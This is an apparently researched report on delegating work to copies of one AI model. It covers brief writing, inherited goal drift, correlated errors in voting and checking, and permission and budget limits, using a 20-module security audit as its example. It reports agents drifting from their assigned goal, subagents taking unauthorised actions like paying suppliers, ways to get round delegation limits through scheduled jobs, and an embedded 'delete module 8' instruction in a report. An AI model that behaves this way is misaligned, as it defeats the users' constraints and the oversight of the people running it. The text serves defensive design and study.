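Although the copies together could make up to twice as many searches as the single agent, forced delegation did worse in 21 of 32 combinations of model, topic and period, and better in 10. But the tasks were short, so the single agent had little need for the fresh contexts that delegation provides.

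Much of the trouble came from details that the orchestrator added to its briefs. The users gave only book titles, but under forced delegation GPT-5 also specified the type of work, such as a novel or a film, in up to 98 percent of its briefs about older books. The type it specified was correct 93 percent of the time for older books and 6 percent for recent ones. The authors it named were correct 95 percent of the time for older books and never for recent ones. The other models added fewer details, but these also became much less reliable for recent books.

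In one case the user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 instead asked its copy for the release year of the Lord Huron song with the same title. The copy answered 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the novel. In another case GPT-5 described the novel *The Calamity Club* as a film. The right book appeared three times in the copy's search results, but the copy still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the guess.

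A copy can't easily correct such a mistake. Its training data ended on the same day as its parent's, so it has no information about the novel either, and its brief doesn't show that the user never mentioned a song. Single agents also added wrong details to their searches, but they still had the user's question in their context when the results came back. The orchestrator's instructions may have contributed, because they told it to make each subproblem self-contained, and a title alone looks incomplete. Banning added details would also exclude helpful ones. For an older book called *Sebring*, the orchestrator correctly named the author, which helped the copy find the right work. A brief can include such details if it marks them as guesses.

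Information was also lost when copies reported back to the orchestrator. When a website refused access to a page, single agents got 73 percent of the affected items right, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation. Some copies didn't report the refusal, so the orchestrator sent more copies to the same blocked site. Stojanovska and colleagues then told the copies to report inaccessible pages. On recent economic data with forced delegation, this raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the single agent's 0.89, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 0.73 to 0.64. An instruction to report failures is easy to add, but it doesn't reliably make up for the information the orchestrator doesn't have.

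### What a copy inherits: "Inherited Goal Drift"

A fork avoids most of these gaps, but its context includes its parent's mistakes, and a model tends to continue the pattern in its context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with a simulated investment fund.

The simulation comes from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether single agents keep to a goal over a long run. Each agent is told, for example, to maximise profit, but receives news items and emails that favour cutting emissions instead. Arike and colleagues counted both wrong actions, such as buying stocks that served the other goal, and failures to act, such as keeping stocks the agent should have sold. All four models drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens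 in the hardest setting. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced drift in every model.

Menon and colleagues used newer models and scored drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money serving the other goal) / total budget

When the agent invests its whole budget, this measure is the share of money in the wrong stocks, from 0 to 1. Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed close to zero.

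The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini, with the record of a run in which it had drifted in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a longer test, where the agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then switch, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps of taking over. The others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

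None of these agents was a copy of the one whose record it inherited. Another experiment was closer to a fork because it used the same model throughout. The model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then Menon and colleagues changed its original instructions to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, and so did Claude when it reasoned at length first. The models received no message announcing the change, so a fork with a clear new assignment at the end of its context should switch more easily.

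These models date from 2025, and the effect was weaker in a second simulation, where agents decided the order in which emergency room patients were seen and most models recovered from the drift. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often current copies will inherit drift, but they show that an agent can resist pressure when it starts fresh and still give way when it starts from another agent's record. Agents can also adopt goals from one another while running, as in the Hugging Face incident of 2026.

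### How much a chain of hand-offs loses

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a simple model of a chain in which each agent briefs the next. If each hand-off keeps the person's intent with probability 1 − e, the share lost after k hand-offs is

1 − (1 − e)^k

With a 3 percent loss at each hand-off (e = 0.03), the chain loses 14.1 percent of the intent after five hand-offs and 26.3 percent after ten. The paper describes the model as conceptual, and the 3 percent is an illustration, not a measurement. The formula assumes that every hand-off is equally risky, that losses are independent and that no later agent restores what an earlier one lost.

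MasDrift can be used to test these assumptions. In its 600 office tasks, agents are asked to do preparatory work and must leave certain actions, such as paying a supplier, to the user. Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with single agents, networks of equals and hierarchies of one to three levels. Five of their six model configurations used one model throughout, so the agents in those configurations were copies of each other.

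No single value of e fits the results. Across the multi-agent designs, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the user's constraint in 44.7 percent of runs, and copies of GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 1.2 percent. In hierarchies with three levels, 71.9 percent of the losses occurred at the first hand-off, while the formula with e = 0.03 predicts about 34 percent. A constant e could produce the observed share only if every hand-off had a 70 percent chance of losing the constraint.

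One explanation is that the first hand-off replaces the person's words with a model's version, and later hand-offs mostly pass that version along. Copies also tend to treat the same details as unimportant, so losses along a chain are correlated, and a detail that survives one copy's summary will probably survive the next. Long chains still aren't safe, because shared habits can also push a text repeatedly in the same direction. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that small biases, negligible in one message, can build up as agents pass a text along, until it settles into a typical form. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of translations and found more distortion in longer chains. Adding different models to a chain often increased the distortion, so replacing some copies with other models is not an obvious remedy.

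A later copy can sometimes make up for what a brief leaves out. It will know that programs should never store passwords as plain text even if the brief doesn't say so, but it can't know that the passwords in module 7 are dummies unless it is told. Xu and colleagues found partial recovery in hierarchies made up only of Sol. The constraint was missing or weak in nearly half of these runs, yet the copies took a reserved action in only 1.0 percent of tasks. When Sol led and the cheaper Nano did the work, the constraint went missing about as often, but the rate of unauthorised actions was 24.9 percent. The Sol copies' caution protected the user even though the briefs had failed. A company that tests Sol only with copies of itself could miss the weakness in its briefs and then expose it by switching to cheaper subagents.

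The formula doesn't capture the added risk in deeper trees. Unauthorised actions rose from 2.7 percent of tasks with one level to 19.8 percent with three, while lost constraints showed no steady increase. Xu and colleagues conclude that deeper trees mainly give agents more chances to violate a constraint that has already been lost. Their deeper trees also had more agents and hand-offs, so the study can't isolate the effect of depth.

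The audit has only one layer, so k = 1 and the number of briefs matters more than the length of the chain. Suppose the orchestrator writes 20 briefs separately, and each has an independent 3 percent chance of omitting "change nothing". The chance that at least one copy lacks the instruction is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46 percent. If the orchestrator writes the instruction once and reuses the text, the chance falls to 3 percent, but an omission then reaches all 20 copies. Reuse is still better because a person can check a single text.

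### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to include the person's original request word for word. This adds perhaps a few dozen tokens and lets the copy compare its assignment with what the person wanted. The brief must then specify which part of the request belongs to the copy, or the copy may start on the rest. It must also include anything relevant the person said later in the conversation.

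Xu and colleagues tested a stricter use of the original request. A separate agent read only the request and the list of tools and wrote a rule for each tool, and the system checked every later tool call against these rules. This reduced unauthorised actions in every model configuration, and overall completion fell by 1.6 percentage points. They compared this with passing the rules down the tree, where each parent could tighten but not relax them. That prevented all unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5 percent of the calls the work required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points, because parents couldn't foresee what the agents below them would need. The experiment tested checks on actions, not the wording of briefs, but it is a good reason to refer copies back to the person's own words instead of relying on each parent's version.

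A list of constraints helps if it tells the copy what to do. Sun and colleagues repaired damaged hand-offs one part at a time. Restoring only the unmet condition, such as a missing approval, reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2 to 73.4 percent. Restoring an explicit label that told the agent to stop reduced it to zero. When Wang and colleagues tested vague phrases such as "use discretion", private information leaked in 73 percent of cases with GPT-5-mini, 50 percent with DeepSeek-R1-32B and 38 percent with Qwen3-32B. Explicit constraints kept the rate below 15 percent for all three.

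A more formal list doesn't necessarily work better. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an orchestrator quote each requirement exactly and add a condition that a program could check. The program discarded any quotation that was not in the request and compared the final decision with the remaining items. Each main experiment used one small model, so the agents were copies. In runs without an attacker, gpt-oss-20b violated a requirement in 11.1 percent of cases with this method and 2.8 percent with an ordinary structured hand-off. For gemma-4-12b the figures were 16.7 and 8.3 percent. Chen and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. With another model, Qwen3-8B, they found that the remaining risk came from mistakes in extracting the requirements, since a program can strictly enforce a list that is wrong. A further check on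 the list before the hand-off refused between 11.1 and 45.8 percent of harmless requests, depending on the model.

Asking the copy to restate its task before starting takes one short exchange and can reveal a misreading, but not a mistake already in the brief. The copy looking for *The Night We Met* would have said it was looking for a song, and the orchestrator would probably have approved because it had made that assumption itself. The restatement is more useful if someone compares it with the original request.

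Sharing the full context protects against omissions, but it uses the most tokens and passes on the parent's mistakes. A fork suits a subtask that depends on many details of a conversation that has gone well. For the audit, most of the parent's conversation would be irrelevant to any one module.

Limiting the depth of delegation only slightly reduces completion for many tasks. In MasDrift, cutting delegation from three levels to one lowered completion by 4.6 percentage points and unauthorised actions by 17.1 points. The third level added almost nothing to completion.

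A supervisor can also watch for drift while the agents work. Shen and colleagues trained one to decide when to interrupt and what to suggest. It had its own weights, so it was not a copy of the agents it supervised. On search tasks, it raised a single agent's score by 6.66 points, with about one intervention per task, and a five-role team's score by 5.34 points. Without the training, the supervisor made the team's results worse, so asking another copy to monitor the others may also make results worse.

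### Two briefs for module 7

For module 7, where the user has said that the passwords are dummies, an orchestrator might write this brief:

> Audit module 7, the customer login service, for security vulnerabilities. Be thorough. Look for injection flaws, weak encryption and hard-coded passwords, and make sure critical issues are dealt with. Return a short summary.

The brief reads well, and a person skimming 20 like it might approve them all. But it leaves out the instruction to change nothing, and "dealt with" could lead the copy to edit the code. It doesn't mention the dummy passwords and even tells the copy to look for them. "Customer login service" may be a guess from a folder name. Asking for a short summary encourages the copy to leave out failed checks and patterns that look minor.

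A better brief would be:

> The user's request, word for word, is "Audit these 20 modules for security flaws, list the flaws by severity, and change nothing." Your part is module 7 only, in the folder src/module07. Other agents have the remaining modules. Do not edit, create or delete any file, even to fix a critical flaw. If a check would change a file, skip it and say so in your report. The user says the passwords in test_accounts.json are dummies, and asks you not to report them as a leak but to report any other password you find in the code. The folder name suggests that this module handles customer logins, but this is unconfirmed, so check it before relying on it. For each flaw, give the file, line, severity and the code that shows it. List separately any files you could not read, checks that failed, odd patterns you judged minor, and anything this module relies on another module to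 check. If you find no flaws, say so. Finish when you have read every file in the folder once and followed up anything suspicious. If this brief conflicts with the user's request, stop and report the conflict.

The last paragraph gives the copy a stopping point for its search and lets it report "no flaws", which removes a reason to pad the list. Separating the user's statements from the orchestrator's guess lets the copy question the guess while still relying on what the user said. The report on other modules also helps the additional copy that traces permission checks across the codebase.

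This brief takes roughly 300 of the 5,000 tokens that the budget allows for each copy's instructions. Only the folder, the facts from the user and the unconfirmed details need to change from module to module, so the company can check the shared text once, before the first copy starts, and then read just those few lines in each of the 20 briefs.

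## Checking and combining the copies' work

A copy can follow a good brief and still make a mistake, and the orchestrator then has to judge the report without having read the code. It can ask another agent to check the report, put the same question to several copies and take the majority answer, or run a test. How well each method works depends largely on whether the checker would have made the same mistake.

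### How errors compound

Suppose each of the 20 copies in the audit has a 98 percent chance of reporting correctly on its module, and the copies fail independently. The chance that all 20 reports are right is

0.98^20 = 0.668

or about 67 percent, so one audit in three contains at least one bad report. The average number of bad reports is only 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. A company that fixes flaws as it learns of them can live with that, but a company that wants to certify the whole product needs all 20 reports to be right.

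If a check catches a share c of the errors and the copies correct every error it catches, the error rate per module falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × (1 − c). With c = 0.8, the rate is 0.004 and the chance of a clean audit rises to 0.996^20, or about 92 percent.

Another copy of the same model may be a much weaker checker. Suppose 60 percent of the errors come from blind spots it shares with the worker, and it misses all of these but catches 80 percent of the rest. Then it catches a share c = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of all errors, the error rate per module is 0.0136, and the chance of a clean audit is 0.9864^20, or about 76 percent. The 60 percent is illustrative, but the check uses the same number of tokens whatever the true share is. A checker can also reject good work. If it wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct reports, it will send back about one per audit, and the worker may then replace a right answer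 with a wrong one.

If the copies share a blind spot, their errors are correlated, which raises the chance of a perfect audit. In the extreme case, all 20 reports are right 98 percent of the time and all 20 are wrong 2 percent of the time. The average is still 0.4 bad reports per audit, but they all occur in the same few audits. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can also use it in every module.

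### Taking a vote

If five copies vote and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.0086

Suppose five copies answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. The majority is wrong when at least three copies are wrong, which has probability 10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵, or about 0.9 percent. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose three or four copies out of five. More copies would cut the error rate further. Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows, provided that voters are independent and each is right more than half the time.

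Suppose instead that in 6 percent of cases the question hits a blind spot and all five copies err together. Each copy's overall error rate is still 10 percent, so its error rate in the other 94 percent of cases must be

q = (0.10 − 0.06) / 0.94 = 0.0426

With q in place of 0.1, the first formula gives 0.00072. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

0.06 + 0.94 × 0.00072 = 0.0607

or about 6.1 percent, seven times as often as with independent copies. A hundred copies would only bring this down to 6.0 percent. The errors of any two copies in this example have a correlation of 0.57.

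### How alike the errors are

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, each in teams of up to 30 copies, on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The correlation in whether two copies were right ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. Increasing a team from two copies to 30 raised the accuracy of its vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

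The reason is that a vote among copies converges on the answer the model gives most often. Voting removes occasional slips when that answer is right, but when it is wrong, adding votes makes it more certain to win. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, made one model's copies less alike but did not improve their vote, because the additional answers were wrong in different ways.

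These models were small, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, and most had to answer before explaining. The two that reasoned first had less correlated errors (0.66 on average, against 0.81 for the rest), and going from one copy to 30 raised their accuracy by 2.8 and 7.2 points. Current agents usually reason before they answer, so they may gain more from voting than these models did on average.

Li and Hai (2026) tested a task closer to review work in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions and short programs, some with planted faults. When one model judged the same item three times, its errors had a mean correlation of 0.84 and a median of 1.00, and taking a majority vote hardly helped. Between open-weight models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6.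 Li and Hai estimate the correlation of an underlying score, which gives higher values than directly comparing right and wrong answers.

They also give a formula for the error rate that remains however many voters there are:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 90 percent of the time, an unlimited number of copies (ρ = 0.84) would reduce the error rate from 10 to 8.1 percent, removing about a fifth of the errors. An unlimited number of equally accurate but different models (ρ = 0.6) would reduce it to 4.9 percent, removing about half.

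Repeated runs can be almost identical. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to represent voters, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of them. Llama, Meta's open model, did so for 84 to 90 percent. For the group of voters that the models represented worst, five runs were no more accurate than one.

Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both missed a question on a test with four answer choices, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Shared errors weaken checking because a model used as a judge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In that study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company.

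Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. On two similar tasks, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

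Results from other fields are similar. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek amounted to 1.03 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions the vote missed a right answer that some model had given.

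These panels mixed different models, so copies of one model probably err together more often than the panels' members did. One way to make copies less alike is to give them different material. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) had one model classify speakers at city council meetings from three presentations of the evidence. Of the errors made with each presentation, 24 to 30 percent were unique to it, and a majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for the best presentation alone. In the audit, one copy could read a module file by file while another traced each input from where it enters the program.

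### Reliability amplification and MAKER

Christiano discussed how errors compound in a 2016 post, *Reliability Amplification*. His example combines ten decisions, each with a 1 percent chance of being bad. If any one bad decision spoils the result, it is bad about 10 percent of the time. If ten such results are then combined into a larger decision, and so on, failure soon becomes almost certain.

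Reliability amplification means making each decision more reliable before combining it with others, for example through a majority vote. With three independent copies, an error rate of ε becomes

3ε² − 2ε³

which turns 1 percent into 0.03 percent. A result that depends on ten such decisions is then bad 0.3 percent of the time, less often than a single decision was at the start. As long as ε is below about 3 percent, the vote removes errors faster than combining ten decisions adds them, so the process can continue through many levels. This protects only against random failures. Christiano treated inputs that make the model fail nearly every time as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

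*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same principle on a large scale. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The agents were all copies of GPT-4.1-mini, although an ordinary program started them. Each copy received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move and the new position.

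For each move, MAKER kept asking new copies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a copy is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

and the chance of s moves without an error is this number to the power s. Suppose p = 0.999. A single copy per move would have practically no chance of finishing. With k = 2, the chance is about 35 percent, and with k = 3 it is 99.9 percent. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few additional votes per step. MAKER used k = 3 and completed every move correctly.

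Voting worked here because the model's most common answer was right at every step, and the errors were mostly random slips. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. Some steps were still unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short answers but roughly 1 in 10 for those above 700 tokens.

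The work had to be divided finely because the computation needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of steps assigned to each copy. A copy that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will get 100 steps in a row right only 37 percent of the time, and wrong answers can differ in many ways.

A task permits this method if:

- someone can divide it into small steps in advance;
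- each step needs only a short description of the current state;
- a program can tell whether two answers are the same;
- the right answer is the model's most common answer at every step.

Long calculations and fixed procedures for processing records may qualify. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so MAKER showed that copies can carry out a plan reliably, not that they can devise one. The audit as a whole doesn't qualify, because nobody can list the steps of a search for unknown flaws and two correct reports may be worded very differently. Some parts of it do, such as checking whether a particular function verifies the user's permissions before it writes to the database.

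### When one agent's error reaches the others

Copies that vote don't see one another's answers, but in most agent systems the copies read each other's output at some point, and an error can then spread. Kim and colleagues, whose main teams consisted of copies, measured error amplification in two ways. The task-level measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, was about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the record of a run to estimate how much additional work coordination failures caused. With a single agent set at 1.0, this estimate was 17.2 for agents working separately and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator.

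The trace-level figures are much larger because a run can waste a lot of work and still end in the right answer, while a failed task counts once however many mistakes it contains. The task-level measure also can't exceed 1.87, because single agents failed 53.4 percent of tasks on average and a team that failed every task would score 1 / 0.534. Calculated from the average success rates, the task-level measure is 1.18 for separate agents and 1.01 for teams with an orchestrator.

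The 17.2 figure therefore can't mean that separate copies fail 17 times as often. On its own, the trace-level measure didn't significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for factors such as efficiency. It does highlight a real design difference, because the system only joined the separate agents' outputs, while an orchestrator could compare them. In 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases at baseline, an agent lost track of something already established, compared with 8.3 percent with an orchestrator.

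Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single false claim spreads from round to round. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t, then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × s_j(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the chance that the claim passes along one of these links in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim, for instance after checking it. The first part of the formula covers agents that already rely on the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

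A small error tends to grow if β × R > δ, where R is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix showing who reads whom. R is higher when agents have more links. It is √20, or about 4.5, when an orchestrator keeps exchanging messages with 20 copies, and 20 when all 21 agents read one another. If each copy sends one report and reads nothing afterwards, errors can't circulate, so a mistake about module 7 can reach the final list but not the other copies.

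An error in the orchestrator's messages spreads fastest. For teams with an orchestrator, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.67 and δ at zero. If the orchestrator keeps repeating a false claim, 67 percent of the other agents will rely on it after one round and 1 − 0.33² = 89 percent after two. The estimates come from experiments that tracked the spread of planted claims, so they don't measure how often false claims arise. The equation applies to mixed teams as well as copies, but copies may have a higher β because a claim that one of them finds plausible will probably seem plausible to the rest.

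Xie and colleagues also built a layer that traces claims through the messages and intervenes when one starts to spread. It kept the false claim from taking hold in at least 89 percent of runs. More simply, an orchestrator can record which copy first made each claim and what evidence it gave. Otherwise, five reports that repeat one unsupported statement can look like five separate confirmations.

Checking the final answer comes too late for some failures, because a reviewer who sees only the finished report can do little about a bad brief or a missing message. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures they found in records of multi-agent runs into 14 types under three headings. The first, specification and system design, would include a brief that fails to tell a copy not to change anything. The second is misalignment between agents, as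 when a copy notices a problem in another module and doesn't report it. The third is verification, which covers missing, incomplete and incorrect checks. In one of their examples, a chess program passed review because the checking agent checked things like whether the code compiled, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess. The headings describe what went wrong in the collaboration, so they apply whether or not the agents are copies.

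### Choosing a check

| Check | What it is likely to catch | What it is likely to miss | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy with fresh context | Slips, skipped files, claims that the code doesn't support | Blind spots of the model, mistakes in a brief that it also receives | Compare each finding with the lines it cites |
| A different model | Slips and some of the first model's blind spots | Errors common to both models | Read the riskiest modules again |
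| A program or test | Any failure the test covers | Anything outside the test | Reproduce reported flaws |
| A person | A misread request, wrong priorities, facts about the business | Details buried in long reports | Settle severity and disputed findings |

A checking copy should have the person's request and the code, and reach its own verdict before it sees the report. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let copies revise their answers after reading each other's. This nearly doubled accuracy on school mathematics, but the gain was the same with one peer as with 29, and much of it probably came from the chance to reason before answering again. Six of the 13 models did significantly worse in larger teams than in teams of five copies, possibly because several copies repeated the same wrong intermediate result. One careful second look is therefore a better use of tokens than a long discussion. A reviewing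 copy may also approve unethical work, and this risk needs to be tested separately.

A different model is a better reviewer than a copy if it is about as accurate as the first model. A much weaker one will raise false alarms and miss flaws that a copy would have caught. Including it in a vote can also make the result worse, because its vote counts as much as the best model's. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, the best mix of five models scored 83.2 percent, while its strongest member scored 86.8 percent alone.

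Tests help most when copies sometimes find the right answer but can't agree on it. In the same experiments, the share of questions that at least one of 30 copies answered correctly was 4.8 to 20.1 percentage points higher than the accuracy of their vote. A test that recognises right answers could recover that difference. For a reported flaw, the test might be a short script that tries to log in without a password. It would run on a separate installation of the software, because the user asked the agents to change nothing. The test can confirm a flaw, but it can't show that the copies have found every flaw. If a copy also writes the test, someone should check what it measures.

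When no test exists, the orchestrator should compare the copies' reasons, not just count their reports. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for this from the same mathematics of correlated errors. In a code review, one report that quotes the vulnerable line deserves more weight than four that say the module looks fine.

A majority rule is also wrong for the audit because missing a flaw usually costs more than investigating a false alarm. Suppose each copy misses a given flaw 10 percent of the time and all copies miss it together 6 percent of the time, as in the voting example. If the orchestrator keeps every flaw that either of two copies reports, it misses

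0.06 + 0.94 × 0.0426² = 0.0617

or 6.2 percent, almost the same as a majority of five. The price is more false alarms, which the tests and a person then have to remove. In their own tests, Li and Hai reduced expected losses by 15.7 percent by choosing the number of votes required for approval instead of always using a majority. Most of the gain came from considering what each kind of mistake would cost, and the rest from modelling the correlation.

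The audit's token budget is too small for a second reading of every module. Its reserve of 144,000 tokens covers about three more modules at 46,000 tokens each, so a different model should read the modules that handle logins, payments and permissions. The five free searches already provide a partial second look at the rest, and comparing findings with the lines they cite takes far fewer tokens than reading whole modules.

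The company could also measure how well its checker works by planting 20 known flaws in a separate copy of the code and counting how many the checker finds after the worker has missed them. The flaws should be of different kinds so that they don't all test the same blind spot. If the checker finds 16, the estimated catch rate is 80 percent, but with so few flaws the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 percent. Finding only six or seven would suggest that the checker shares most of the worker's blind spots, and the company should then try another model or write more tests before it pays for more copies.

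## Setting permissions, lines of authority and stopping rules

A checker sees a copy's report only after the copy has finished, which is too late if the copy has deleted a file or run up a large bill. The company therefore has to decide before the audit starts what each copy may access and spend, which agents may start more copies, and how to stop them all. The brief should state these limits, but a copy can misread a brief, so the software that runs the copies should also enforce the limits.

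### What a copy inherits

A subagent should never have more authority than its parent. Otherwise an agent without access to the payment system could make a payment by starting a copy that has access. Hermes and another agent system, ZeroClaw, apply this rule in different ways.

According to ZeroClaw's *Delegation & SubAgents*, the tool for starting a subagent always produces a copy. The subagent runs on its parent's model, without the tool for switching models, and inherits its parent's permissions unchanged. The code can narrow these permissions, and it rejects any change that would add a folder or command or raise the spending limit. But the current release gives owners no setting for narrowing them, so a company that wanted read-only copies would have to make the parent read-only too.

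In Hermes, the call that starts a subagent has no field for tools, so a model can't give a subagent a tool that the model itself lacks. The one way around this is for the owner to let subagents run under other user profiles, whose passwords and keys they then use. Nous Research warns owners to list only profiles whose access they are happy to give the agent. ZeroClaw has a separate tool for passing work to a differently configured agent. It is off by default and works only if both agents have the same risk profile, which is ZeroClaw's name for a set of permissions.

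Checking each copy's permissions separately can miss a danger because, as Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a group of agents may have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. In the audit, one copy might read customer records in module 7 while another uses the web to look up known vulnerabilities. Neither can leak the records alone, but they could leak if a record reaches the orchestrator in a report and the orchestrator repeats it in the other copy's brief. The company should therefore check the combined permissions of the whole delegation tree. For the audit, it could download the vulnerability lists beforehand and give no copy access to the web.

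Tight permissions can also block useful work, as they did in MasDrift when parents could tighten the rules for their children but not relax them. This is less likely in the audit because the company knows in advance that a copy only needs to read one folder and run checks on a separate installation.

### Budgets and limits on growth

Hermes and ZeroClaw limit their subagents as follows.

| Setting | Hermes | ZeroClaw |
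|---|---|---|
| Model | The parent's, unless the owner chooses another | Always the parent's |
| Writing to shared memory | Blocked | Allowed, under the parent's identity |
| Limit on work | 250 tool-calling turns for each subagent | Hourly actions and daily cost, shared with the parent |
| Layers of subagents | One, which the owner can raise | One, fixed |
| Subagents at once | Ten, which the owner can raise | No number given |
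| Time limit | None, but the software interrupts a subagent that stops making progress | None |

When each copy has its own limit, the total allowance grows with the number of copies. Ten Hermes subagents with 250 turns each can take 2,500 turns. In ZeroClaw, the parent and its copies share limits on actions and spending, so an agent can't enlarge its budget by starting copies. But one copy stuck in a loop can use up what the others need.

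The audit needs both kinds of limit. Its plan gives about 46,000 tokens each to the 25 copies that read a module or search freely. If the company allowed each copy 60,000, together they could use the entire budget of 1.5 million, leaving nothing for the copy that traces permission checks or for the final list. A shared limit of 1.2 million for these 25 copies would keep 300,000 tokens for the rest of the work.

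A copy that reaches its limit should return what it has and mark it as unfinished. Otherwise, the orchestrator could mistake a report on half of module 14 for a clean result on all of it. Hermes adds this mark automatically. It also rejects a batch that exceeds the limit on simultaneous subagents, instead of silently dropping the extra tasks. With the default limit of ten, the orchestrator would have to send the 20 modules in two batches.

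If every agent may start b subagents and the tree may have d layers, the total can reach

b + b² + … + b^d

With Claude Code's three layers, if each agent started 20 others over a session, the total would be 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420, even though only 20 could run at once.

Someone also has to decide when an agent may start copies. Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* distinguishes consent for a single request from standing consent. While the mode is on, Claude sends parts of every substantive request to parallel subagents by default; otherwise, the user has to opt in each time. A user who turns the mode on for the audit should turn it off afterwards, or the next request may also start copies.

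A copy with permission to schedule jobs could get around ZeroClaw's one-layer limit on delegation, because ZeroClaw treats a scheduled job as a new top-level run, which may start its own layer of copies. Hermes prevents this by withholding the scheduling tool from subagents.

### Whose instructions a copy should follow

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their models should weigh instructions from different sources. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "principal" for anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to. The main principals are Anthropic, operators (who build products on Claude) and users. Principals are defined by their role, so another AI agent can be one. When Claude directs subagents that are also Claude, the orchestrator acts as their operator or user. It should treat the results they return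 as information, like a document or a search result, and not as instructions from a principal.

Authority runs from an agent to the copies it delegates to, not the other way. The copy assigned to module 7 should follow its brief, within limits. If its report includes the sentence "Now delete module 8", the orchestrator should treat that as information about the report, and perhaps as a sign that something has gone wrong, but not as an instruction.

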